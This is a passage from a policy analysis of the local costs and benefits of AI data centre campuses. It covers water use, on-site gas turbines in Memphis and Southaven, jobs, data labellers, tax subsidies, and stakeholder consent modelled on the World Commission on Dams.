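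If the example campus withdraws one litre for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, it takes 3.5 billion litres a year, or 9.6 million a day. Of that daily amount, about 7.2 million litres evaporate and 2.4 million go to the sewage works. One litre is a fairly high assumption. Han and colleagues collected 2024 company figures that work out at about 0.7 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing for five of the largest operators, with a range from 0.13 to 1.8.

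Power stations use water too, mainly to cool the steam that drives their turbines. Some take more than 200 litres from a river for each kilowatt-hour and return nearly all of it, warmer. Power stations usually consume less than 5 litres per kilowatt-hour. The Water Foundation cites an estimate that generating electricity for American data centres consumed 211 billion gallons (800 billion litres) of water in 2023, over ten times what the data centres themselves consume in a year.

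Any such total depends heavily on how much of the evaporation from reservoirs the analyst attributes to hydropower. Masanet gives an American figure of 84 litres per kilowatt-hour if the analyst attributes all of it, and 4.3 litres if the analyst subtracts what the valley lost before the dam and shares the rest with irrigation and the reservoir's other uses. If the example campus got a tenth of its power from dams, the first method would add 29 billion litres a year and the second 1.5 billion. Masanet found that estimates of data centre water use could differ about 24-fold using only assumptions from published American studies. A reviewer should therefore report power station water separately. It is seldom drinking water, and it may come from a river in another state.

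### Small national totals and large local peaks

Data centres use little of America's water. Han and colleagues project that they will withdraw 80–150 billion gallons (300–570 billion litres) in 2030 if they use water as they did in 2024, which is 0.6–1.1% of what public water systems withdraw. Their share of consumption would be higher, at 4–7%. Both shares would roughly halve with steady gains in efficiency.

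But a town can't draw on the country's total water supply. Unlike electricity, which crosses state lines easily, water is heavy and expensive to pump, and the United States has about 50,000 separate community water systems. According to the Water Foundation, two-thirds of new data centre construction since 2022 has been in areas that were already short of water.

Norwalk, Iowa, has about 15,000 residents and probably about 6,000 homes. In March 2026 it had 0.65 million gallons (2.5 million litres) of water a day in reserve for new industrial customers. The example campus would need almost four times that on an average day, the same amount that 18,000 average American homes use indoors.

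Engineers size a water system for the day of highest demand, so a data centre's peak water use matters more than its average. Han and colleagues estimate that a data centre with cooling towers uses at least 2.2 times as much water on the hottest day as on an average day, which is 21 million litres for the example campus. The latest federal survey, from 2006, found that water systems serving 100,000 to 500,000 people had an average of about 15 million litres a day of spare treatment capacity. Han and colleagues think the situation today is similar or worse.

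A design that saves water over the year may save much less on the hottest day. Many newer data centres use dry coolers for most of the year and spray water into the air on hot days. One such centre in Iowa had an estimated peak water use of at least 6.5 times its average. The table applies these ratios to the example campus, assuming that the spray system needs a fifth as much water over the year as cooling towers do.

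| Cooling system | Water a year | Average day | Hottest day | Electricity a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | 3.5 billion litres | 9.6 million litres | 21 million litres | 3.5 terawatt-hours |
| Dry coolers with spray on hot days | 0.7 billion litres | 1.9 million litres | 12 million litres | Between the other two |
| Dry coolers only | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | 3.7–3.9 terawatt-hours |

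The spray system cuts the yearly total by 80% and the hottest day by only about 40%.

### Trading water for electricity

The last column of the table comes from a comparison of two data centres that one company runs in Nevada. The one that mostly avoids evaporating water uses 6.4–10.2% more electricity over the year for the same computing. For the example campus, that is an extra 220 to 360 gigawatt-hours a year.

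The difference in electricity use between water cooling and dry cooling is greatest on hot afternoons, when the grid is already strained. Technology companies say that water cooling cuts electricity use by 25–35% in those conditions. If so, a campus that draws 500 megawatts with cooling towers would need at least 667 megawatts with dry coolers. The companies that quote this range are often asking a town for water, so a reviewer should check it against meter readings.

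Masanet is more optimistic about dry cooling. New AI racks can be cooled with liquid as warm as 45°C, which a dry cooler can supply without a chiller when the outside air is 40°C or below. Most places are cooler than that for most of the year. Han and colleagues reply that air still has to cool about a fifth or more of the equipment in these racks, and that companies building the newest campuses still reserve large amounts of water. Both points can be true, since a company may reserve water for rare heatwaves. The reviewer should ask for the temperature at which the liquid enters the racks, because that largely determines whether the campus needs the water.

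Storing water could ease the conflict. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) models a 105-megawatt site where a large enough tank greatly reduces the highest daily draw on the town's supply. The example campus could stay within its 9.6 million litres during a ten-day heatwave if it had 114 million litres stored, about 46 Olympic swimming pools. That is expensive but feasible. A month-long heatwave would require three times as much, which is why Han and colleagues are less confident in tanks.

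### Who pays for the pipes

In four recent American projects, new public water capacity cost roughly $6 million to $14 million per million litres a day. At those rates, building enough capacity to supply the example campus on its hottest day would cost $120 million to $300 million. The upper figure is 2% of what the owner spends on computers. If Norwalk's 6,000 households paid instead, each would owe $20,000 to $50,000.

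In practice, the developer often pays. State laws commonly require large users to contribute their share, and one technology company has committed up to $400 million to public water works for its new Louisiana campuses. It is less certain that the developer will pay when the work has to be funded before the contribution arrives. Newton County, Georgia, expects its water rates to rise 33% in two years, against about 2% in a normal year, unless it finds outside money to expand the system for new industry and future growth. One request for a data centre there was for 6 million gallons (23 million litres) a day, and a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water".

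Even if the company pays for construction, the town can still be left with costs, because water utilities usually charge by volume. The campus with spray cooling would buy only 0.7 billion litres a year, but the town would have to keep 12 million litres a day ready for it and maintain the plant for decades. A better charge would cover reserved capacity, as Ohio's tariff for data centres does for power, and would include an exit fee. In 2022, West Des Moines Water Works instead said it would consider only new data centres that could cut their peak use significantly.

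A town can also lose the chance to grow. When a Virginia county considered raising a data centre's supply from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day, it recorded that this would "impair economic and other development opportunities" in places that depend on the same water. Nobody's bill goes up immediately, but the next housing estate or food factory may have no water to connect to. Han and colleagues propose that a company add as much peak capacity as it uses, which would protect the town's reserve.

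Even when the money is available, that capacity can't always be added in time. The Indiana campus with the closed loop may have to wait until 2031 for its full water supply, which depends on a public project that takes about six years and costs more than $1 billion. Finding and developing a new water source can take twenty years or more.

### Wells, farms and the river below

Few data centres have their own wells, but many towns do, and a town may have to pump more groundwater to supply a campus, which lowers the water table around its wells. The owner of a farmhouse with a shallow well may then have to drill deeper, and will struggle to prove which pump was responsible. American coal mine operators already have to replace water supplies that their mines damage. A similar rule for campuses would work best if the developer paid for monitoring wells before construction and had to repair any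 nearby well that failed, unless it could show another cause.

The effect on farms depends on where they get their water. Homes that withdrew the same 9.6 million litres a day would return about 8.4 million through the sewage works, while the campus would return 2.4 million, so the river downstream would have 6 million litres a day less with the campus than with the homes. The campus's yearly evaporation would irrigate about 440 hectares of a crop that needs 600 millimetres of water in a season. Losing that much water would be serious on a small river but trivial on the Mississippi. A campus built on 440 hectares of irrigated cropland might use no more water than the crop did.

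In much of the western United States, water rights belong to whoever claimed them first, so a new campus or its town may have to buy rights from a farmer. The farmer chooses to sell, but the sale can also affect people who did not choose it, such as a farm worker who loses a job or a neighbour who now has to maintain a shared canal with fewer others.

A reviewer who looks at one campus at a time will miss the combined effect. Suppose five towns along a river each approve a campus that consumes 4% of the dry-season flow. Each town's study could truthfully report a small effect, yet the river would lose a fifth of that flow. The Commission had seen this happen with series of dams. It asked planners to study the whole river basin before choosing projects and to add up the projects' effects. It also wanted every large dam to release an *environmental flow*, enough water to support the fish, farms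 and people downstream.

For a campus, the equivalent would be a limit written into the water permit. When the river or aquifer fell below a set level, the campus would have to stop withdrawing water and use its tanks, dry coolers or spare computing capacity elsewhere. Thames Water, Britain's largest water company, has reportedly discussed restricting data centres during the hottest periods. But low rivers and high electricity demand often come together, and switching to dry cooling then would add to the strain on the grid. The water authority and the grid operator would have to set the limit jointly, and on the worst days the owner might have to run fewer computers.

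Memphis, Tennessee, gets its drinking water from a single aquifer. When the AI company xAI began building its Colossus data centre there in 2024, it promised an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater for industrial use. In March 2026 the company, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, said its recycling plants would protect about 4.7 billion gallons (18 billion litres) of the aquifer's water a year. It paused the work a month later, according to Pallone (2026), a letter to Elon Musk from the senior Democrat on the House energy committee. City officials had never obtained a binding agreement. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that finishing the plant would cost another $100 million and that the company now says work could restart in early 2027.

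### Land

AI campuses resemble dams least on land, because no campus has displaced people on anything like the same scale. American developers usually buy from willing sellers, often through an option, which is a right to buy at an agreed price by a set date. If the example campus covers 200 hectares, the 30 gigawatts at the top of Epoch AI's American forecast would need about 12,000 hectares at the same density, compared with about 37,000 for the Sardar Sarovar reservoir alone.

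The local effects are still uneven. When a council rezones a farm for industry, the land's value can multiply at once. Suppose a developer pays $100,000 a hectare for a 200-hectare farm that was worth $20,000 a hectare as farmland. The owner gains $16 million. If noise and traffic cut the value of 300 nearby $200,000 houses by a tenth, their owners lose $6 million in total. The rezoning vote does not itself require the seller or the developer to compensate them. A tenant who farmed the land loses a livelihood and gets none of the sale price.

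House prices could also rise, if the campus pays enough tax to improve the schools or a developer wants to buy adjacent land. A reviewer should compare sales close to the site with sales a few miles away, before and after the announcement. The reviewer should treat renters separately, because they lose nothing when a house loses value and may pay less rent.

Landowners who don't want to sell are most at risk of losing their land along the new power lines, because utilities in most states can take land for a line by compulsory purchase. They may live many miles from the campus, and the distribution table needs a row for them.

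### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A campus that can't get enough grid power quickly may burn gas on site. The energy data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre earns $10–12 million a year per megawatt, according to Scientific American. At that rate, opening the example campus a year early would be worth $5–6 billion. On-site power can keep the cost off other customers' electricity bills, but it exposes people who live nearby to exhaust and noise. SpaceXAI's campuses are the best-documented case.

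xAI's first Memphis campus, Colossus 1, is in a former appliance factory near mostly Black neighbourhoods that have lived with heavy industry for decades. The company brought in temporary gas turbines in 2024, and the county health department ruled that they needed no air permit. In early 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. A few months later, flyovers by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of environmental lawyers, found 35 turbines on the site. The county issued the permit in July 2025.

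The civil rights organisation NAACP and a local group appealed, arguing that the temporary turbines had run illegally. The county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal by 6 votes to 1 in December 2025, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. xAI's lawyer told the board that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud", and the health department's lawyer said federal officials had advised that the turbines needed no permit. xAI told the television station WREG that the temporary turbines were gone by then.

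Nobody can say with confidence how much the turbines changed the air, because the neighbourhoods closest to the site had no permanent monitors to provide a proper baseline. At the request of TIME, researchers at the University of Tennessee compared satellite readings from before and after June 2024. Average nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs, had risen by 3%, but peak levels around the site had risen by 79%. The peak figure fits the residents' complaints, though satellites measure the gas from far above and can't easily separate one site from its industrial neighbours. In June 2025, the city's contractor found no dangerous level of ten pollutants. De Chant (2025) reported in *Air quality tests around xAI’s Memphis data center raise questions* that the environmental lawyers objected that the tests had left out a key pollutant. Short tests would also tend to miss the peaks.

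The turbines for Colossus 2 are over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Pallone, a consultant told the state regulator in August 2025 that the company planned 16 temporary turbines. By July 2026 the regulator had counted 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Mississippi treated them as mobile because they sat on trailers, and let each run for up to a year without an air permit. But in January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency stated in a rule that it regulates gas turbines as stationary sources even if they are portable.

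The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens sue polluters. Its demands include an end to unpermitted operation, the best available pollution controls and daily fines, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, by the law group Earthjustice. The plaintiffs calculated that the 27 turbines then on site could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Pallone cites a court exhibit that puts the larger fleet at about 5,000 tons. Both figures estimate what the turbines could emit, and actual emissions may be lower.

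The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened AI innovation and national security. The court refused on 19 October, and on 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own motion. Brown found that the state had told xAI it was exempt, but that this view did not bind the court and that the plant is not a mobile source (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide whether xAI must pay or shut anything down. In July, the state signed an agreement that lets 13 turbines run past their one-year limit until the end of 2026 and sets a timetable for removing the others, some well into 2027.

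Even the maximum fine, $124,426 a day for each violation, may be too small to change a company's plans. If the court treated the plant as one violation, a full year would cost about $45 million. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the two Memphis campuses, so SpaceX would recover the fine in little more than a day. If the court counted 27 turbines as separate violations, the fine for a year could reach $1.2 billion, or about a month of payments. An order to stop running the turbines would matter much more, which is probably why the Justice Department's case was about the power supply.

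Noise is easier to trace to the plant than pollution. An acoustics firm estimated in March 2026 that the plant's low-frequency noise could be 4 to 16 times as loud as the usual background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. SpaceXAI built a $7 million sound wall, but Scientific American's reporter could still hear the plant inside nearby homes. Taylor Logsdon, who bought a house nearby for $79,000, says the noise keeps her children awake and that the family couldn't afford to move. Over four months, her air monitors recorded fine particles above the federal daily standard about a third of the time, though they can't show where the particles came from. Logsdon and other residents have filed a class action over lost sleep and falling property values. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to throw out several of the suit's claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise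 Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

Removing the temporary turbines won't end the dispute, because Mississippi has granted a permit for 41 permanent ones at the same site. More than 300 people came to the public hearing, and every speaker opposed the permit. The permanent turbines should be cleaner and quieter than the trailer-mounted ones, but a study that the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) publicised before the decision estimated that they would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage. The NAACP has appealed because the permit doesn't require xAI to pay for offsets, which are cuts in pollution from other sources nearby. The Memphis area already fails the federal smog standard, and the NAACP argues that state rules made offsets compulsory.

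## Counting jobs, working conditions and public subsidies

Developers usually answer complaints about bills, water and noise by pointing to jobs and tax revenue. Reviewers can check both, but the number of jobs depends heavily on which workers they count. Some workers build a campus, others run it, and others, often on another continent, label data and screen harmful content for the AI models that run there.

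### Builders

The most detailed official study is *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the audit staff of Virginia's legislature. Company representatives told JLARC that about 1,500 people work on a site at the height of construction and that one building takes 12 to 18 months to build. Most construction spending goes to Virginia firms that clear land, put up steel and install electrical and cooling equipment. An electrician starts at about $24 an hour and can earn about $56 once fully trained, or $116,000 a year before overtime, without a college degree. One electrical union in northern Virginia has expanded its training courses from 300 apprentices to 500.

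Peak numbers overstate construction employment. The example campus has 1,500 builders at its peak but perhaps 1,000 on average. Over three years that is 3,000 job-years (one person working for one year), the same as its 150 permanent staff provide in 20 years. A press release that promises "1,650 jobs" adds temporary construction jobs to permanent ones.

The data center industry supports about 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia. JLARC attributes 59,000 of them to construction and equipping, including jobs at suppliers and in shops where the builders spend their pay. Those 59,000 jobs last only while companies keep building. An electrician in Virginia can usually move to another site nearby, but in a rural county that gets one campus, the builders may come from elsewhere and leave when the work ends. A reviewer should ask contractors where their workers live, how many hours they worked and how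 many injuries they had.

### Permanent staff

A typical data centre building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, according to JLARC. That is one for every 5,000 square feet, compared with one for every 650 in some distribution centres. About half of the workers are employed by contractors, as electricians, pipefitters or security guards. Pay averages about $100,000, though guards probably earn much less than engineers. Larger sites don't necessarily employ many more people. Tech Policy Press cites newspaper reports that the largest data centres in Ohio and Texas had hired fewer than 150 permanent employees.

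Food & Water Watch, an American campaign group, calculates in *Artificial Jobs* that Virginia's data centres have created one direct permanent job for every $54 million invested since 2020. But about two-thirds of data centre investment in Virginia goes on equipment, mostly from out of state, so this figure partly reflects the price of computers. George Mason University (2026) calls it misleading to claim either that data centres create tens of thousands of permanent jobs or that they create almost none, which seems fair.

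It is harder to tell whether the jobs are additional. JLARC's consultants used a model that adds up the jobs that spending supports, and such models don't normally account for what the workers would have done otherwise. Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University, compared long-term employment across 254 Texas counties and found that data centres had added effectively no net jobs, The Verge Today reported. Hicks's result is better evidence than the model on permanent jobs in a typical county, but it doesn't show that builders gain nothing, or that northern Virginia, with its cluster of specialised firms, would have as many jobs without data centres.

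### Data labellers

AI companies also need people to write example answers, rate a model's output and label violent or sexual material so that the model learns to avoid it. Most of these people work for outsourcing firms or as freelancers on online platforms. Nobody has a reliable count of them. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people did online gig work, but the share who do this work for AI companies is unknown.

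Pay for AI data work varies widely. In 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of abuse for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. In the United States, a 2025 survey by the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, found median pay of $15 an hour for about 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. The survey covered only about 160 people, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The recruiting company Mercor said in 2025 that its contractors, many of them lawyers, doctors and other specialists, averaged more than $85 an hour.

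The labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025). The workers described anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Interviews can't show how common such harm is. Many of the workers Equidem approached refused to talk because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, and a survey would meet the same refusals.

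These labellers are a test of the dams method because they are not neighbours of any site. A reviewer who surveys the area around the example campus will find builders, technicians, farmers and residents, but no labellers. The distribution table for the campus has no row for them, and a construction union in the workers' seat could hardly represent them.

Dam planners made a similar mistake when they counted the families in the valley to be flooded but often ignored people downstream who lived by fishing or by farming land that the river covered each year. The Commission's answer was to study the whole river basin. The equivalent for AI is to follow the contracts from the company that rents the computers to the firms that supply its labelled data.

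Suppose the AI company at the example campus buys 5 million hours of labelling a year, an invented figure. That is full-time work for 2,500 people, almost 17 times the permanent staff. Paying each of them $2 an hour more would cost $10 million a year, less than 0.1% of the price of the computers. But one model may use several campuses and one campus may serve several models, so there is no correct way to assign a share of the 2,500 to this site. It makes more sense to count labellers once for each AI company and to take evidence from groups such as Kenya's Data Labelers Association.

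Unlike downstream villagers, labellers are paid and accepted the job, so a company could argue that they are not involuntary risk-bearers. That argument is reasonable for labellers who knew what the work involved and had other options, but less so for those who learned only after signing that the job meant reading about child abuse. Both groups have rights as workers, and the Commission's test covers people with rights at stake as well as those who bear risks.

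### Three kinds of subsidy

The biggest subsidy in most American states is an exemption from sales tax. Businesses normally pay state and local sales tax on servers, often about 6%, but an approved data centre pays none. According to News From The States, 38 states offer tax incentives specifically for data centres. The job requirements can be very low. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study for Georgia's state auditor, lists the minimum for a county with fewer than 30,000 people as five jobs and $25 million of investment.

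A property-tax abatement reduces the yearly tax on land, buildings or equipment for a set period. Good Jobs First, an advocacy group that tracks subsidies, estimates that the campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest in operation, received two abatements worth a total of $8.2 billion over periods of up to 50 years (Fortune, 2026). The third kind of subsidy is cheap land, and its cost is the market value minus the price paid. Developers pay $100,000 a hectare, so if the county gave away the example campus's 200 hectares, it would lose $20 million, which is small compared with the tax breaks.

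For the example campus, a 6% exemption on $15 billion of equipment costs $900 million, or $6 million for each of the 150 permanent jobs. This calculation leaves out a good deal, although critics of subsidies often quote figures like it.

This estimate leaves out construction jobs and replacement computers. With 3,000 job-years of construction and 3,000 of operation over 20 years, the exemption costs $150,000 per job-year. But data centres typically replace their computers about every five years, and Virginia exempts the replacements too. Four sets in 20 years, at the same price, would raise the exemption from $900 million to $3.6 billion, or $600,000 per job-year. Washington State ended its exemption for some replacement servers in April 2026, according to *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Venable. A state that wants to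 keep an exemption could do the same with little risk, because a company that has already built a campus is much less likely to leave.

### Would the campus have come anyway?

The most important omission is whether the example campus would have come to the state without the exemption. If it would have gone to another state, the exemption costs nothing, because the state would never have collected the $900 million. If it would have come anyway, the exemption costs the state $900 million and adds no jobs. Across many similar campuses, the average cost depends on the share that would have come anyway.

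| Share that would have come anyway | Tax lost per campus | Permanent jobs gained per campus | Cost per job gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 million | 135 | $0.7 million |
| 50% | $450 million | 75 | $6 million |
| 70% | $630 million | 45 | $14 million |
| 90% | $810 million | 15 | $54 million |

So the simple figure of $6 million is right only if half of the campuses would have come without the exemption.

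Official studies disagree about the share of investment that would have come without the exemption. JLARC estimated in 2019 that this share was 10% in Virginia, with the exemption responsible for the other 90%. Georgia's evaluators used the same 90% figure in their 2022 study, so the two states' apparent agreement rested on a single estimate. By 2025 Justice and Shepherd had a national database and state records on 34 data centres, and their statistical model attributed only 30% of Georgia's construction to the exemption, with the other 70% estimated to have happened anyway.

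Research on subsidies in general supports the higher share. The Upjohn Institute, a research centre in Michigan, estimated in 2018 that companies would have made the same choice without the incentive in 75% to 98% of cases, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). But JLARC points out that California and northern New Jersey, which have no exemption, have small data centre markets for places so close to large cities and technology or finance companies. JLARC also says that nobody can determine the exemption's importance precisely. Much of JLARC's evidence came from companies that save money through the exemption. Georgia's estimate is probably more accurate for places with good connections and spare power, because power is now scarcer than tax breaks.

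Whether Virginia gains or loses from its data center tax exemption depends on how much of the investment would have come without it. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) estimates that investment made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will bring the state and its localities $5.3 billion in other taxes over five years. The exemption on that investment was worth $3.2 billion. If all of the investment had come without the exemption, Virginia would have collected both sums, $8.6 billion. If 10% had come, it would have collected $0.9 billion, so the exemption gained it about $4.4 billion. If 70% had come, it would have collected $6.0 billion, so the exemption lost it $0.7 billion. The break-even share is about 62%. The Department, which assumes 10%, reports a smaller gain than this method gives because it first subtracts the whole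 exemption from the revenue, as if Virginia had paid it out in cash.

These totals combine local and state budgets. About two-thirds of the $5.3 billion goes to counties and cities, while the state gives up most of the sales tax, so the distribution table has separate rows for the county and for state taxpayers.

### What the audits count as a job

Georgia's state auditors made a mistake on the same question. They first reported that the exemption had created 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 operating jobs in 2025, then cut the figures to 8,505 and 1,641 three weeks later, according to GPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster. The corrected figures are 30% of the originals because the auditors' first summary had credited the exemption with every data centre in the state, including the 70% that would have come anyway.

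The corrected summary, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), puts the cost at $42,646 a job. This figure divides one year's lost tax by one year's jobs, mostly in construction, so it is more comparable to the $150,000 per job-year than to the $6 million. It also counts all the exempted tax as lost, including tax on data centres that would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. Excluding that tax lowers the cost to about $29,000 a job.

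The strongest case for the exemption comes from JLARC's comparison with Virginia's other incentives, which Cardinal News (2026) set out in a column by its founding editor, Dwayne Yancey. For every $1 million the state gives up, JLARC credits the data centre exemption with 84 jobs, against 137 for grants and far fewer for other tax exemptions. The data centre exemption therefore costs about $12,000 a job. Dividing the tax the industry saved in 2023 by all 74,000 jobs it supports gives a similar figure, so the 84 jobs include builders, suppliers and restaurant staff.

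Yancey also calls the $6.1 million of personal income per $1 million a return of 6.1 to 1, but that income goes to workers and business owners. The state gets back 48 cents for each dollar it exempts, slightly better than the 41 cents of its average incentive. Georgia's estimated return is much lower, about 9 cents, because its evaluators credit the exemption with only 30% of the activity. They still estimate that a dollar exempted adds $2.86 to the state's economy, compared with $1.32 if the state collects it and spends it on public services. The $1.32 leaves out the value of the services, such as a better school.

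States have been bad at predicting what these tax exemptions will cost. Texas expected to waive $130 million in 2025 and waived more than $1 billion. Illinois's annual cost rose from $10 million to $370 million in four years, and Virginia's cost was about 16 times the early projections, according to Bloomberg Government. Georgia has raised its estimate for fiscal 2026 to $2.5 billion, and its local governments, which did not grant the exemption, are projected to lose $1.1 billion that year, according to a Good Jobs First study reported by AutoInformed. The exemptions generally have no annual limit, so the cost grows with the price and number of chips. Fourteen states don't disclose the cost, and only 11 name the companies that benefit.

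In June 2026 Virginia's legislators compromised by keeping the exemption but taxing data centres' electricity use. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) describes the tax as the first of its kind statewide, and *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026) reports that it is capped. Up to the cap, the tax at least rises with the strain a campus puts on the grid, whereas a company gains more from the exemption the more equipment it buys.

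### Counties where residents pay less

Data centres have most clearly helped residents through local property tax. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, and they provide 45% of local taxes in its fiscal 2027 budget, according to *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) by Loudoun Coalition, a residents' group. Buddy Rizer, the county's head of economic development, told the Washington Examiner (*How Loudoun County’s commercial tax base initiative*) that business property saves the average homeowner about $3,800 a year and has let the county cut its residential tax rate by 48 cents per $100 of value.

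The two numbers are consistent for a house worth about $790,000 if the old rate would otherwise still apply. That assumption is generous, because counties often lower rates when house prices rise, though bills can still go up. Blue Ridge Leader reported that Loudoun kept its rate at 80.5 cents in 2026 and the average homeowner's bill still rose by about $141, though the county also cut its tax on vehicles. Residents have probably saved a lot, but less than $3,800 each.

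In April 2026 the board of neighbouring Prince William County cut the real estate tax rate from 90.6 to 86.5 cents and raised the rate on computer equipment from $4.15 to $4.50 per $100, according to the county's *Board of County Supervisors Adopts FY2027 Budget*. The average residential bill fell by $56, although higher stormwater and waste fees offset about $22 of that for owners of detached houses. Renters benefit only if their landlord passes the saving on.

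How much a county gains depends mostly on its own tax rate. JLARC calculated the tax on $150 million of computer equipment over five years in different Virginia localities and got results from $0.4 million to $10.8 million. The example campus has 100 times as much equipment, so its tax would be between $40 million and $1.1 billion. Over those five years, a county with the top rate would collect more than the state gave up on the first set of computers, while a county with the bottom rate would collect less than 5% of what the state gave up.

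Abatements and low valuations can reduce the revenue further. Fulton County, Georgia, has faced accusations of assessing data centres below their value, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Georgia's evaluators found that a typical $2 billion complex near Atlanta would owe $33.6 million a year, of which local governments waive $5.9 million. A county can put a minimum yearly payment into a community benefit agreement, a contract between a developer and local groups, so that the revenue doesn't depend on later valuations.

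Dependence on one industry is also a risk. Computers lose most of their taxable value within about five years, so revenue drops if the owner delays replacing them. The Loudoun Coalition expects the county's building boom to end, so it wants the county to slow its spending and use the extra money to borrow less.

The gains are also very uneven. In the county of 10,000 people that hosts the example campus, the highest rate would raise about $216 million a year, or $21,600 per resident. The next county would get none of this money, though it may share the aquifer and power grid.

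## Deciding who must be consulted, who must agree, and when

The county next to the example campus would usually have no vote on the project, because only the county with the site decides on rezoning. The Commission's test of rights and risks does not depend on county borders. The Commission also set out a procedure for applying the test.

### From rights and risks to seats

Planners begin by listing every right that a project affects. The World Commission on Dams included property rights, customary rights and the rights of developers and investors. It also included rights to religion and dignity, as well as rights to land and water. It assumed that nobody's right cancels anybody else's, so people whose rights conflict have to negotiate.

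Planners then list the risks and note who chose to take them. A company that builds dams can demand a higher return for a risky project or turn it down, but a family in the valley can do neither. The family's losses may start years before anyone approves the dam, because banks won't lend to improve a farm that a reservoir may cover. Project planning had traditionally counted only the investors' risk. The Commission counts other people's risks too because it holds that people with a stake in a decision are the best judges of which risks they will accept for which benefits.

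The holders of these rights and risks then get seats in a *stakeholder forum*, a temporary body that the government's planning agency convenes. Its membership can change from stage to stage. Scientists or campaign groups take part on behalf of rivers and wildlife, and public money covers travel, lost income and technical advice for groups that couldn't otherwise attend. For the example campus, the lists might look like this:

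| Group | Right or risk | Did they choose it? | What they are owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, investors and AI companies | Their capital | Yes | A seat |
| Electric utility | Cost of new plant | Mostly | A seat |
| Farmer who sells the site | Property | Yes | The agreed price |
| Landowners on the route of a new power line | Property that the utility can take | No | A seat |
| Farms and towns that share the water, in either county | Water rights, shortages | No | A seat |
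| People within earshot or downwind | Sleep, health, house value | No | A seat |
| Indigenous people with rights to the land or water | Land, water, culture | No | A seat, and consent |
| Households on the same grid | Higher bills | No | A seat for a consumer advocate |
| Builders and permanent staff | Injury, rights at work | Partly | A seat for a union |

The Commission wanted the groups at greatest risk to have a correspondingly large role in decisions, but "greatest risk" is ambiguous when many small losses add up. If 300 households near the campus each lose $20,000 in house value and 67 million people each pay 75 cents more for capacity, the ratepayers lose more in total, but the neighbours lose far more per person.

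The Commission probably had the loss per person in mind, since it wrote mostly about livelihoods and survival. In any case, a forum for one site can't do much for 67 million people, because every other campus on the grid also affects the price. Their advocates would do better before the regulator, or on a commission that covers the whole grid. The advocate's seat on the site's forum is for local costs, such as a substation the utility builds for this campus.

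Whether a risk is chosen or imposed can also change. Someone who buys a cheap house beside a working campus has accepted its current noise, but not the noise it will make after it doubles in size. So the planning agency should draw up the lists again for every expansion.

### Acceptance and consent

The Commission asked for two kinds of agreement. From most affected groups, it sought public acceptance, which their representatives show by signing binding agreements after open negotiations, once they have had enough time and information to understand the terms. A well-attended hearing or a favourable poll would not be enough. From indigenous and tribal peoples, it sought free, prior and informed consent, which means agreement given without pressure, before the decision and with full information. These peoples choose how to express consent according to their own customs, and settle the method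 with the forum before planning starts.

The Commission thought developers needed to get agreement more than once. If a tribe holds rights to the river that supplies the example campus, the developer would need the tribe's agreement before choosing the site, again when the design is ready, and again for any expansion.

Residents who refuse to sign can force mediation, but the government can ultimately overrule them. The consent requirement gives indigenous peoples more power, and governments later attacked it as a veto. A farmer whose family has worked the same land for a century might ask why an indigenous neighbour with an equal loss should have a stronger claim. The Commission's answer is that states took land and self-government from indigenous peoples, and ordinary law has not protected what they have left.

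Who counts as indigenous therefore matters, but some countries have no legal definition. For those countries the Commission proposed five tests: continuity with a society that existed before colonisation, a history of subjugation or exclusion, vulnerability in the development process, close attachment to ancestral land, and recognition as a distinct group by its own members and by others.

According to Mongabay, the Anacé people of northeastern Brazil asked federal authorities in 2025 to cancel a $10 billion TikTok data centre on their land. They said the project had violated their right to consultation and that their concerns about water had been dismissed. Their case had made no progress when Mongabay reported on it after a United Nations meeting in July 2026. TikTok did not answer Mongabay's questions, so the public account is one-sided.

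One of their leaders, Roberto Anacé, said the project had separated relatives and caused fights. The Commission anticipated this problem, and its guidelines call for assurances that nobody will divide or coerce a community during negotiations. A developer can usually find some members who will sign, so a signature is weak evidence of consent unless the community chose its representatives before the offers began.

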